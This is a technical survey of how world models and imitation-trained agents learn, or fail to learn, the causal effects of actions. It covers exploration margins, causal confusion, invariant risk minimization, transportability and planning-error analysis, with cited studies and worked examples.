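The models differ on whether a higher setting raises or lowers the pressure. A planner choosing among these three settings to minimize the pressure would pick −1 with one model and 2 with the other. If it has the wrong model, the pressure ends up at 1.1 or 1.0, which is higher than the operators' 0.8.

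Some random variation in the operators' choices would break the tie. Zhang and colleagues study policies of the form

$$a_t = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,K z_t + \sigma \eta_t,$$

where $K$ is the operators' usual rule, $\eta_t$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ sets how much they explore. The transition margin is then $\sigma^2$, so the guarantee holds for any $\sigma$ above zero, as long as the representation margin is also positive. But it holds only for a model with exactly the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can exceed that loss by $\delta$ on the operators' own actions and have an error of $\delta/\sigma^2$ on a wider range of actions. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the error is 100 times larger.

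To see why, suppose a predictor equals the true one plus an error $D(a - \mu(z))$, where $\mu(z)$ is the operators' average action in state $z$ and $D$ is a number. The error is zero when the operators take their average action. Their deviations from $\mu(z)$ have variance $\sigma^2$, so the mean squared error on their actions is $D^2\sigma^2$. If a planner tries actions that deviate from $\mu(z)$ with variance 1, the mean squared error is $D^2$.

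Suppose the tank's true values are $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0.3$, the state has variance 1, and $\sigma = 0.1$. A model with $B = -0.1$ and $A$ close to 0.9 has $D = -0.4$. Its extra error on the operators' actions is 0.0016, while unavoidable noise contributes about 0.36. Getting the direction of the valve's effect wrong therefore raises the loss by less than half a percent. On the wider range of actions, the extra error is 0.16.

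The theorem guarantees that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. In the tank, ordinary linear regression would need about 900 transitions to reduce the standard error of $B$ to 0.2, half the distance between the two candidate values. With $\sigma = 0.01$, it would need about 90,000. Weak exploration therefore increases the data needed to learn effects, but doesn't make learning them impossible. The more practical danger is that a developer who looks only at the prediction loss would hardly notice an error in $B$.

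Zhang and colleagues tested this with two-dimensional states and actions, four nonlinear observation functions, and 100,000 transitions per run. They varied $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall spread of actions the same. At $\sigma = 0$, the models accurately predicted the results of the behaviour policy's actions, but they made large errors on other actions and couldn't separate the contribution of the state from that of the action. These errors shrank as $\sigma$ grew. The models recovered the state well throughout, so poor representations can't explain the errors.

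A planner then used each model to compare 210 action sequences and chose the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to a goal. Every goal was the true endpoint of one of the sequences, so planning with a perfect model would have had no error. With little exploration in the training data, the chosen sequences often ended far from where the model predicted. With the most exploration, the planner's error nearly disappeared. In another experiment, there was no sudden failure when the representation margin dropped below zero, which suggests that this part of the guarantee is stricter than necessary.

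### Predictors that ignore the action

If the training data has too little variety of action, a predictor can learn to model the expert's behaviour and ignore the action that a planner proposes. *AnyGoal* checks trained models for this by holding the state fixed, changing the action, and measuring how much the prediction changes. In Push-T, one of its training tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. When the agent is far from the block, the expert usually heads towards it, and the models' predictions respond less to the action. Similar patterns appear in tasks about moving between rooms, inserting a peg and handling a cube. Low sensitivity isn't always a mistake, though, because an agent pressed against a wall does have less influence on where it goes next.

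Giving the models new goals is a stronger test. The benchmark has eight tasks with the same physics as the training tasks. Each position and action is familiar from training, but many of the combinations are rare or new. In Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it has to push the block so that it forms a plus sign with the target. The table gives the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded for four models that work from images and one that receives the true positions.

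| World model | Push-T (training task) | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 |
| DriftWorld | 43.3 | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| Transformer with true positions | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 |

Much of the image models' drop on Avoid-T probably comes from how they represent unfamiliar arrangements of agent and block, rather than from a failure to learn what actions do. As the last row shows, a transformer trained on the same expert's behaviour solved Avoid-T every time when it had the true positions.

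Stack-T is better evidence of a problem with action effects, because success fell even when the model was given the true positions. Its next-step prediction error was 476 times higher than on Push-T, where the error was tiny. The result of pushing a block depends on exactly where the agent makes contact, so the model learns less about one combination of position and action from experience with another.

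The Sensorimotor World Model was the only image model that held up on Avoid-T. In training, it also has to infer each action from the observations before and after it, which encourages the network to keep information about the parts of the scene that the agent controls. However, the model's performance still dropped sharply on Stack-T, and one model is too few to show that this extra task explains the Avoid-T result.

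Researchers can run a similar test on video generators by altering the scene instead of the action. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 50 simulated scenes with chain reactions, such as a line of falling dominoes. They made 2,832 variants by deleting, moving or resizing an object or changing its mass, and reran the simulation for each. They then gave nine open video models the first frame and a description of the scene, and had them generate what came next.

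The researchers used 225 pairs of original and altered scenes to check whether the generated motion changed where it should and stayed the same elsewhere. The models did poorly on both counts for all four kinds of alteration. The best scores for preserving motion that should not have changed were around 0.25 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Some pairs of videos were almost identical even though the alteration should have had major consequences, while others differed in the wrong way.

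Part of this failure has little to do with interventions, since a model that can't keep the dominoes in place will fail the original and altered scenes for the same reason. In unaltered scenes, the overlap between generated and simulated motion averaged only 0.19, and it fell to 0.04 when the motion also had to happen at the right time. In an audit of 90 videos, 84% first went wrong because the scene didn't stay consistent or an expected event didn't occur.

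Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt raised the average score for producing the right events from 0.19 to 0.33, but the timed overlap reached only 0.07. The test is therefore good evidence that these nine models are unreliable simulators, but weaker evidence about whether a video model that simulated the original scenes well would respond correctly to a change.

### Mistaking the reasons for an action

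A policy trained to imitate an expert can similarly mistake what causes the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driver who brakes for pedestrians in a car whose dashboard lights up when the brake is on. A policy that sees both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This works well on recordings, because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. When the policy drives the car, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so it may never start braking.

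A policy that can't see the dashboard has to rely on the road, so it drives better despite having less information. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. The resulting policies predicted the expert's recorded actions well but performed worse when they acted on their own.

They train a policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by running the policy or asking the expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods supply information that the recordings lack. The problem can arise even when nothing is hidden. The pedestrian and the light are both in view, but the recordings don't separate them well enough, much as the operators' data didn't separate the pressure from the valve setting.

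The error that Ortega and colleagues analysed, in which a model takes its own action as evidence of what an expert knew, does involve hidden information. Suppose 5% of a company's servers are frozen at any time. Engineers restart a server if and only if a monitoring page shows that it is frozen, and the page doesn't appear in their transcripts. A language model trained on these transcripts generates a restart command without having seen any monitoring page. In the transcripts, a restart is conclusive evidence of a frozen server, so the model then predicts as if the server had been frozen, even though the correct probability is still 5%. It might go on to write an incident report about a failure that never happened.

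Ortega and colleagues call such errors auto-suggestive delusions. Later observations can correct them, for example if the terminal shows that the server was running normally. Training can also prevent them if the learner chooses the actions and an expert says at each step what they would have done. The recorded actions then no longer depend on what the expert knew, so the learner stops treating them as clues to it. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own attempts should help for a similar reason: the agent sees the results of actions it chose without knowing what the expert knew. The risk is therefore greatest for agents that have learned only from other people's transcripts.

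### Learning to experiment by watching

*Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model trained only on other people's behaviour can still learn how to find out about cause and effect.

In one experiment, an agent learned to imitate an expert that worked with small systems of linked variables. The expert first changed variables to see what happened, then used what it learned to raise a target variable. The training data left out every system in which one particular variable influenced another. At test time, the agent faced systems in which that link mattered most. It experimented, discovered the link and used it. Language models could also apply such strategies when their prompt included a few examples with explanations and reasoning.

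This doesn't conflict with Yu's results. The expert's experiments are interventions, the record shows their outcomes, and the expert chose them without secret knowledge of the system. The agent learns the procedure by watching the expert, then intervenes at test time to learn the facts about a new system. Internet text contains many similar records, including laboratory reports, debugging sessions and accounts of failed repairs. A language model could therefore learn a good deal about causation from next-word prediction, even though it never intervenes during training.

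The strategy's main limitation for safety is that it depends on trying things. An agent can learn which setting controls a log file by changing it and looking, but it can't responsibly run a command to learn whether it destroys the only copy of a database. For that, it needs a disposable copy, a reliable record of someone else's mistake, or a model that generalizes correctly from safer actions.

### When explicit causal structure helps

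Such a model might be easier to learn if its design already reflects causal structure. Madapathi tested whether such a design helps with limited data or new combinations of actions, using simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables. About half of the training steps included a random intervention on one variable. Because the interventions were random and the variables were observable apart from some measurement noise, a generic predictor could also learn the effects with enough data.

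The causal model has a separate small network for each variable, learns which variables feed into it, and treats an action as setting a variable directly. A planner used each model to simulate candidate actions three steps ahead and rejected those that appeared unsafe. The table shows the remaining safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner with the true equations and 1 matches one that assumes actions have no effect. None of the models was trained on actions that set two variables at once.

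| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model of the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best generic model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal model of learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Madapathi overwrote the chosen variables with their new values before the generic models in the table predicted the rest, which removed a large part of these models' disadvantage. The remaining difference was within the noise for single actions in the smaller systems, and clearer for pairs of actions. This makes sense because a model that has learned each mechanism separately can combine them in ways that never occurred in training. With only 500 training steps, the causal model scored 0.29 on pairs of actions in a set of smaller systems, while the best generic model without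 the overwriting step scored 0.48.

The same causal design did much worse when it had to learn its own variables. It applied an intervention on observed variable 3 to latent variable 3, but nothing in training made these the same quantity. This is the mixing problem from the previous section, and here it directly reduces safety. It also makes the good results weaker evidence about robots and computer agents, which often have to work out the relevant variables from images or text. The simulated systems were especially favourable to the causal model, because their true equations had the form it assumes.

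An earlier version of Madapathi's study reported that the causal model reduced safety violations by a factor of 36 compared with a transformer, a claim Madapathi has since withdrawn. The earlier model had learned an empty causal graph in every run, so it predicted each variable from the action alone. It still did well because each candidate action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so the model only had to predict that a variable would take the value it was set to. The unsafe values also lay outside the models' training range. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. A planner can therefore look much safer without having learned any indirect consequences of actions if the test doesn't require them.

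Song and Cai gave explicit causal structure to language-model agents that work across several components, such as a shop's payment and shipping systems. Their method, Causal Compose, records how each component responds to the agent's actions and builds a graph of dependencies. Before the agent acts, the method checks the action's prerequisites and predicts its effects on other components. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and in simulated retail customer service (τ-bench).

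| Agent's world model | ALFWorld | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 |
| Predicts from past sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 |
| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 |

These scores have no confidence intervals, and Song and Cai describe such comparisons as diagnostic. In both environments, agents did worse with the sequence model than with no world model, which fits the theory that observational predictions can mislead. But an agent with the true causal graph did worse than one with a graph that Causal Compose discovered, so the accuracy of the graph can't explain the whole gain.

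The method can also accept false links. Its formal rule keeps a link after a single apparent response, and the proof covers only the chance of missing a real link. If two unrelated components seem to respond to each other by coincidence in 5% of trials, the rule has a 92% chance of accepting a false link between them within 50 trials.

Presentation had a large effect on the agent's success. In one τ-bench test, Song and Cai raised the success rate from 45% to 75% by highlighting the agent's current goal in the prompt, without changing the true causal graph.

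## Learning what stays the same across environments

Most of the tests so far kept the environment fixed and varied the actions. Agents also have to work in environments that differ from the ones they learned in. If the first hospital moved to a town with more resistant patients, for example, the drug's average effect would change, but its effect on a resistant or a non-resistant patient would stay the same.

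This is an example of a principle that the economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed in 1944 under the name "autonomy". The relation between an outcome and its direct causes holds when other parts of the system change, as long as the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. A relation that omits a cause or relies on a side effect may not hold after such changes. A learner with data from several environments can therefore look for relations that hold in all of them.

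### Searching for causes that hold everywhere

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this principle into a statistical procedure. They assume that in every environment $e$ the outcome follows

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e,$$

where $\gamma$ is nonzero only for the causes of $Y$. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of the causes. The candidate variables $X^e$ can have any distribution. The procedure has three steps:

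1. List every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, regress the outcome on it and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. Reject the subset if they differ.
3. Keep only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

Suppose $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1 added at each step. The variance of $X_1$ is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

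| Variables used to predict $Y$ | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 2 | error variance 5 | reject |
| $X_2$ | weight 0.67 | weight 0.83 | reject |
| $X_1$ | weight 1 | weight 1 | accept |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | weights 0.5 and 0.5 | weights 0.5 and 0.5 | accept |

The two accepted sets share only $X_1$, the true cause. The pair passed because neither environment changed the link from $Y$ to $X_2$. If a third environment raised the noise in $X_2$ to variance 4, the weights would become 0.8 and 0.2, and the test would reject the pair as well.

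If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it passes, it contains every variable common to all the sets that pass. The procedure therefore selects a false cause at most 5% of the time, even if nobody knows what changed between environments.

The procedure often names too few causes. With a single environment, the empty set always satisfies the condition, so the procedure can't name any cause. More environments can only add to the causes it can identify. The guarantee also fails if something intervened on the outcome, and the basic version assumes that no hidden factor influences both the outcome and its causes. An exhaustive search is infeasible for the pixels of a camera image, since even 20 candidate variables have more than a million subsets. Pixels are also poor candidates because they only depict the objects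 that cause events.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method for such data. It learns a representation $\Phi$ of the input together with a final prediction rule $w$, and requires the same rule to be optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

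Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The objective needs the error term because an empty representation is perfectly invariant but useless.

Their main example has the same chain as before, but the environments differ in another way. $X_1$ has variance $s$, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $s$, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. To predict $Y$ from both variables, start with $X_1$ and use the difference $X_2 - X_1$ to estimate the noise in $Y$. That difference contains the noise in $Y$, with variance $s$, and the noise in $X_2$, with variance 1, so the best estimate is a share $s/(s+1)$ of it. This gives

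$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{s+1}X_1 + \frac{s}{s+1}X_2.$$

The weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when $s=10$, and 0.05 and 0.95 when $s=20$. Regression on $X_1$ alone always gives a weight of 1, so it is the invariant rule. Peters and colleagues' procedure would reject even this rule, because the spread of its errors changes with $s$.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, pools the data and puts most of the weight on $X_2$. This works very well in the training environments. At $s=10$, the mean squared error is 0.91 with both variables and 10 with $X_1$ alone. But if the variance of the noise in $X_2$ rises to 100, the error of the two-variable rule rises to about 83, while the error of the invariant rule, which uses only $X_1$, stays at 10. The invariant rule is therefore less accurate in familiar conditions and helps only if the unstable relation changes.

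The constraint is hard to optimize, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

$$\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

In this version, $\Phi$ makes the whole prediction and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is positive if scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

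"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method, IRM, on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were flipped, so a model that read every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A model trained the ordinary way scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% test score of a model that saw only grey images.

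### How invariant training fails

With too few environments, a combination of misleading features can look stable. Suppose labels are +1 or −1, and two such features average 1 and 3 times the label in one environment, but 3 and 1 times the label in another. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum averages 4 times the label in both environments. If the noise is also the same, the sum looks invariant. A third environment where both features average −2 times the label would show that it isn't, because the sum would average −4 times the label there.

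In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved a general version of this for a linear model with Gaussian features. IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of misleading features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on misleading features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the right one. A camera image or a web page may contain thousands of such features, but developers rarely have that many distinct environments.

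For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some predictors nearly satisfy the penalty and closely match the invariant predictor on training data, yet behave like ordinarily trained ones in distant environments. The objective therefore does not rule out such predictors, though training will not necessarily find one. In the digit experiment, two environments were enough.

The practical penalty has another weakness, which more environments may not fix. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the digit task to two binary inputs. One stands for the digit and matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other stands for colour and matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table shows each predictor's loss. Always predicting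 zero would give a loss of 0.5.

| Predictor | Training, 80% match | Training, 75% match | Test, 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scaling constraint behind the penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The scaling constraint permits errors that cancel. In the first training environment, its solution predicts 0.956 when the two inputs agree on a positive label, where the true average is 0.946. When only the digit points to a positive label, it predicts 0.294, where the true average is 0.385. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, so multiplying both by the same factor would not help. Kamath and colleagues show that the failure can persist with infinitely many training environments. All three predictors make the same yes-or-no guess, so the errors affect only their confidence, which a planner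 needs to weigh risks.

The advantage over ordinary training mostly disappeared on standard benchmarks. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a benchmark with seven datasets and nine algorithms, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Such a rule matters for the coloured digits because colour improves accuracy in the training environments, so a developer who tunes $\lambda$ on held-out data from those environments will favour a value that lets the model keep using colour.

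Even the original result has been hard to reproduce under other conditions. In the coloured-digit runs of *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), IRM scored 21.5% on the reversed environment and ordinary training scored 21.1%. The paper's own method scored 59.9%, so a higher score was possible.

### Where the evidence stands now

IRM is still less accurate than ordinary training on standard image benchmarks. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), IRM averaged 61.6% on five DomainBed datasets, against 63.3% for ordinary training. On PACS, whose environments are art, cartoons, photos and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 81.1% for IRM, 83.8% for ordinary training and 86.4% for the best newer method it compares.

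Some newer methods beat ordinary training. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) describes one that favours updates that agree across environments. It performed best on all the real image datasets tested, but had no significant advantage on the synthetic ones, which included the coloured digits. Better benchmark scores therefore don't imply that a model has learned to ignore a shortcut.

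IRM does much better when researchers build environments that vary a known shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) inserted three kinds of shortcut into three text datasets. In all nine combinations, IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 percentage points under familiar conditions and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 when the shortcut reversed. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), both methods improved as the shortcut's strength varied more between environments, and IRM improved more in the group with the lowest accuracy. A shortcut that doesn't vary between environments also looks invariant, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

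The main difficulty is therefore finding the right environments, and some researchers now construct them. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng (2026) builds groups of language-model reasoning problems that share a logical structure, since ordinary datasets aren't grouped this way. This works only if the developer already knows which differences shouldn't matter.

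Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote both the IRM and DomainBed papers, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited. One explanation he gives is that a label contains only a few bits of information, too little to identify a mechanism. He suggests asking a language model the same question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers share, though he warns that this can't expose errors that occur throughout the model's training corpus.

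Lopez-Paz also considers the objection that enough data would include every environment and make special methods unnecessary. He replies that the world keeps producing new environments. The objection has some force for common situations, where a large model's training data may well include cases in which the shortcut fails, but much less for the rare situations that matter most to a safe planner.

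### Next-state prediction when appearances change

A next-state predictor's inputs come before the next state, so they can't include its effects. The predictor can still rely on features of the current observation that don't influence what follows, such as the colour of a background. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) adapted invariant prediction to this problem. A block MDP (Markov decision process) is an environment with hidden states in which no two states can produce the same observation.

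The environments share the same hidden states, effects of actions and rewards, but each turns states into observations differently. For example, two robots might operate under the same physics but have cameras at different angles. In a more realistic version, irrelevant parts of the scene can also change over time under rules that differ between environments.

When the relevant variables are already separate inputs, the method uses the procedure of Peters and colleagues to find the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and so on. A planner needs the earlier causes to predict future rewards. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their velocities. Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping all these direct and indirect causes preserves everything relevant to reward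 in every environment of the family, if each environment differs by an intervention on a single variable and variables influence one another only from one step to the next. Finding the causes from data also requires environments varied enough to identify them.

A further theorem bounds the prediction error in a new environment by

$$\delta + 2L\,W_1(\pi,\pi').$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's maximum expected error in the original environment, $L$ measures how sharply the dynamics can vary with the state, and $W_1$ is the distance between the distributions of states in the two environments. With $\delta = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $W_1 = 0.5$, the bound is 1.01. So even a nearly perfect model has a weak guarantee if the new environment leads the agent into different states.

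For images, the method trains one network to encode the shared state and another to encode whatever is specific to the environment. Separate models predict how each part will change, and a decoder combines these predictions to predict the next observation. The first network is also trained to prevent a classifier from identifying the environment from the shared state.

Zhang and colleagues trained this model on a simulated running robot with two background colours and tested it on new colours. It predicted better than a model trained on the pooled data and better than IRM, which they found very brittle to tune. When they changed the camera angle in an imitation task, the method's error still grew, but more slowly than the baselines' errors. In a cart-and-pole task, they gave the agent a noisy version of the true state and a clean copy multiplied by a factor, which was 1 in one training environment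 and 2 in the other. When the factor became 3, performance fell much less with their method than with ordinary training.

These results are encouraging, but the tests changed only the environments' appearance, not the effects of actions. They therefore don't show what would happen if a robot's motor weakened or a software update changed what a command does. The classifier can also cause training to remove too much information. If the robot runs faster in one training environment, its speed helps to identify that environment, so training may remove speed from the shared state. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned about matching distributions in this way, since the distribution of a true cause, like $X_1$ in their example, can differ between environments.

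How a developer writes down actions can matter as much as how the world looks. A robot's command can give a joint's target position or its offset from the current position, and anyone who knows the current position can convert one into the other. Karim and Chlon trained a world model on target positions and then gave it the same commands as offsets (*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, 2026). Its rate of choosing the correct action fell from 53% to 15%.

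Training on both notations restored performance in the changed notation to 40%, while performance in the original fell to 44%. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions made them nearly identical even in the worst case, with performance at about 41% in either notation. Changing the notation had removed no information about the outcome, but a model trained on only one notation had no basis for treating the two as equivalent.

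### Moving a learned effect to a new environment

A planner often knows that a mechanism will change and needs to work out what learned knowledge it can still reuse. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability addresses this with a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the old environment and the new one.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the basic condition. Suppose that once we set the action from outside and know some variables $Z$, the markers carry no further information about the outcome. The effect of the action for each value of $Z$ is then the same in both environments. If the action doesn't affect $Z$, we can average over how common each value is in the new environment, whose distribution is $P^*$:

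$$P^*(y\mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(a),z)\,P^*(z).$$

In the hospital example, the marker is on resistance. If $Z$ is resistance, the formula gives the correct survival rates for the new town, 60% with the drug and 54% without it.

Blood pressure, which was enough to remove confounding in the first hospital, does not meet this condition. Among patients without high blood pressure, the share who survive on the drug would rise from under 2% to about 7%, because more of them would be resistant. Using the old rates would give 58% with the drug and 53% without it. The errors are small here because blood pressure is a good indicator of resistance, and a weaker indicator would produce larger errors. A variable that corrects for confounding in one environment may therefore not be enough to transfer the result to another.

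Liao and colleagues extend the theory to cases where hidden factors influenced the recorded actions. They combine several datasets, using measured variables that stand in for the hidden factor or that affect the action without directly affecting the outcome. This lets them recover rewards and transitions in the new environment. They then choose the policy with the highest worst plausible value, given the remaining uncertainty. Their guarantees depend on a correct causal diagram and suitable extra variables, and next-state prediction supplies neither.

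Even when the diagram doesn't determine a single answer, it can still put an upper limit on the risk. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) calculated the worst-case risk of classifiers for the coloured digits when only the assignment of colours can change. It was about 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.90 for training that minimizes the error in the worst training environment, and 0.65 for IRM. IRM reduced the dependence on colour but was far from removing it.

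### Stable relations that are not causes

A falling barometer predicts a storm in every town, and a model could learn this from a hundred towns without finding an exception. But turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The relation holds in every town because air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm, and because nobody in the data tampered with the barometer.

*Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (Bounos, Groisman and colleagues, 2025) studies stable relations that run from effect to cause, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. In its example, the relation between a background factor $Z$ and the outcome $Y$ varies in strength across environments. One measurement equals $Z$ plus noise, and another equals $Y - Z$ plus noise. Their sum is $Y$ plus noise, so it predicts $Y$ equally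 well in every environment. But both measurements are effects, so changing them would not change $Y$.

Such features are useful for diagnosis but misleading for planning. Invariance identifies the direct causes only when the environments include enough interventions on the candidate causes, which is a much stronger condition than stability across whatever data is available. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher James Woodward making a similar point, that a relation is potentially useful for control if it still holds when we intervene on the variable we would use to control the outcome.

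An agent can make some of those interventions itself. If it turns the barometer's needle at random times, the link between needle and storm disappears for those readings. In the earlier example with variances 1 and 4, setting $X_2$ at random would reduce its weight from 0.5 to 0 and eliminate the pair that had passed the test. The agent also knows when it intervened, so nobody has to divide the data into environments. These interventions go beyond action coverage within one environment because the agent deliberately disturbs the features its model relies on.

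If the agent sets $Y$ directly, it replaces the mechanism it is trying to learn, so it has to intervene on other variables, and it can't control all of them. An agent that prescribes drugs could, with consent and oversight, randomize a treatment, but it can't change how many people in a town are resistant. To learn how survival depends on that number, it needs records of resistance or data from other towns.

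## Why accurate predictions can still give bad plans

A model that has learned the right effects for the environment where the agent will use it still makes small errors. Some arise because the training data covers the possible actions poorly, but others remain even with good data. How much these errors matter depends on how a planner uses the predictions.

### How an agent plans with a learned model

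Most of the experiments below use the same planning loop. The agent has an image of the current scene and an image of the goal, and an encoder turns both into embeddings. The loop has five steps:

1. Propose. The planner draws a few hundred random action sequences.
2. Roll out. The model predicts the embedding after the first action, uses that prediction as its input for the second action, and continues to the end of the sequence.
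3. Score. The cost of a sequence is $\|\hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2$, the squared distance between the last predicted embedding and the embedding of the goal.
4. Refine. The planner keeps the cheapest tenth of the sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and scores those, often for 30 rounds. This search is the cross-entropy method.
5. Act. The agent executes the first action or first few actions of the resulting plan, looks at the new scene and starts again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control.

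The model's predictions are tested against reality only in the last step, when the agent acts. Until then, the planner relies entirely on the model's ranking of the candidate plans, and a low prediction loss doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

The usual loss adds up squared errors regardless of what they affect. Suppose one model overestimates a robot's distance to an obstacle by 0.3 metres and gets everything else right, so its squared error is 0.09. Another model predicts that distance exactly but has a squared error of 0.1 on each of nine irrelevant variables, such as the brightness of a lamp, for a total of 0.9. The second model has ten times the loss but is safer to plan with, because with the first, a path that appears to clear the obstacle by 0.2 metres would hit it.

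Models with the same prediction error can also rank plans differently. Suppose the goal is at position 0, and two plans would really end at 1 and 2. A model that predicts 2 and 3 has the same squared error as one that predicts 2 and 1, but only the second model leads the planner to choose the worse plan. An error shared by all the plans can also change the choice. If a model predicted −1 and 0, both predictions would be too low by 2, and the planner would again choose the worse plan.

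In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split the error of existing models into the error in the average prediction across candidate plans and the error in how candidates differ from that average. They tested four kinds of model on four simulated tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 candidate plans per start. The error in the average was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the average, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with another model, though, correcting the average helped more on two tasks.

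Training with squared error can also lead a model to underestimate the effects of actions. If the predicted differences between plans point only partly in the right direction, the model can reduce its loss by shrinking them. When the cosine of the angle between predicted and true differences is 0.3, the loss is lowest if the predicted differences are 30% of their true size. Min and colleagues saw this on Push-T, the block-pushing task. Further training shrank the predicted differences 20 model steps ahead from 71% to 25% of their true size, with no clear improvement in direction.

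### Errors that grow with each step

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so the model has to work from its own mistakes. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{H-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 25 steps, this is about 0.05 for $L = 0.8$, 0.25 for $L = 1$ and 4.7 for $L = 1.2$. So a one-step accuracy that is high enough for predicting a marble settling in a bowl can be far too low for predicting a pencil balanced on its tip.

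*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how prediction error grows over successive steps in LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together from images. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the model's squared error was 0.0093 after 5 model steps and 0.1488 after 30, a sixteenfold increase for six times as many steps.

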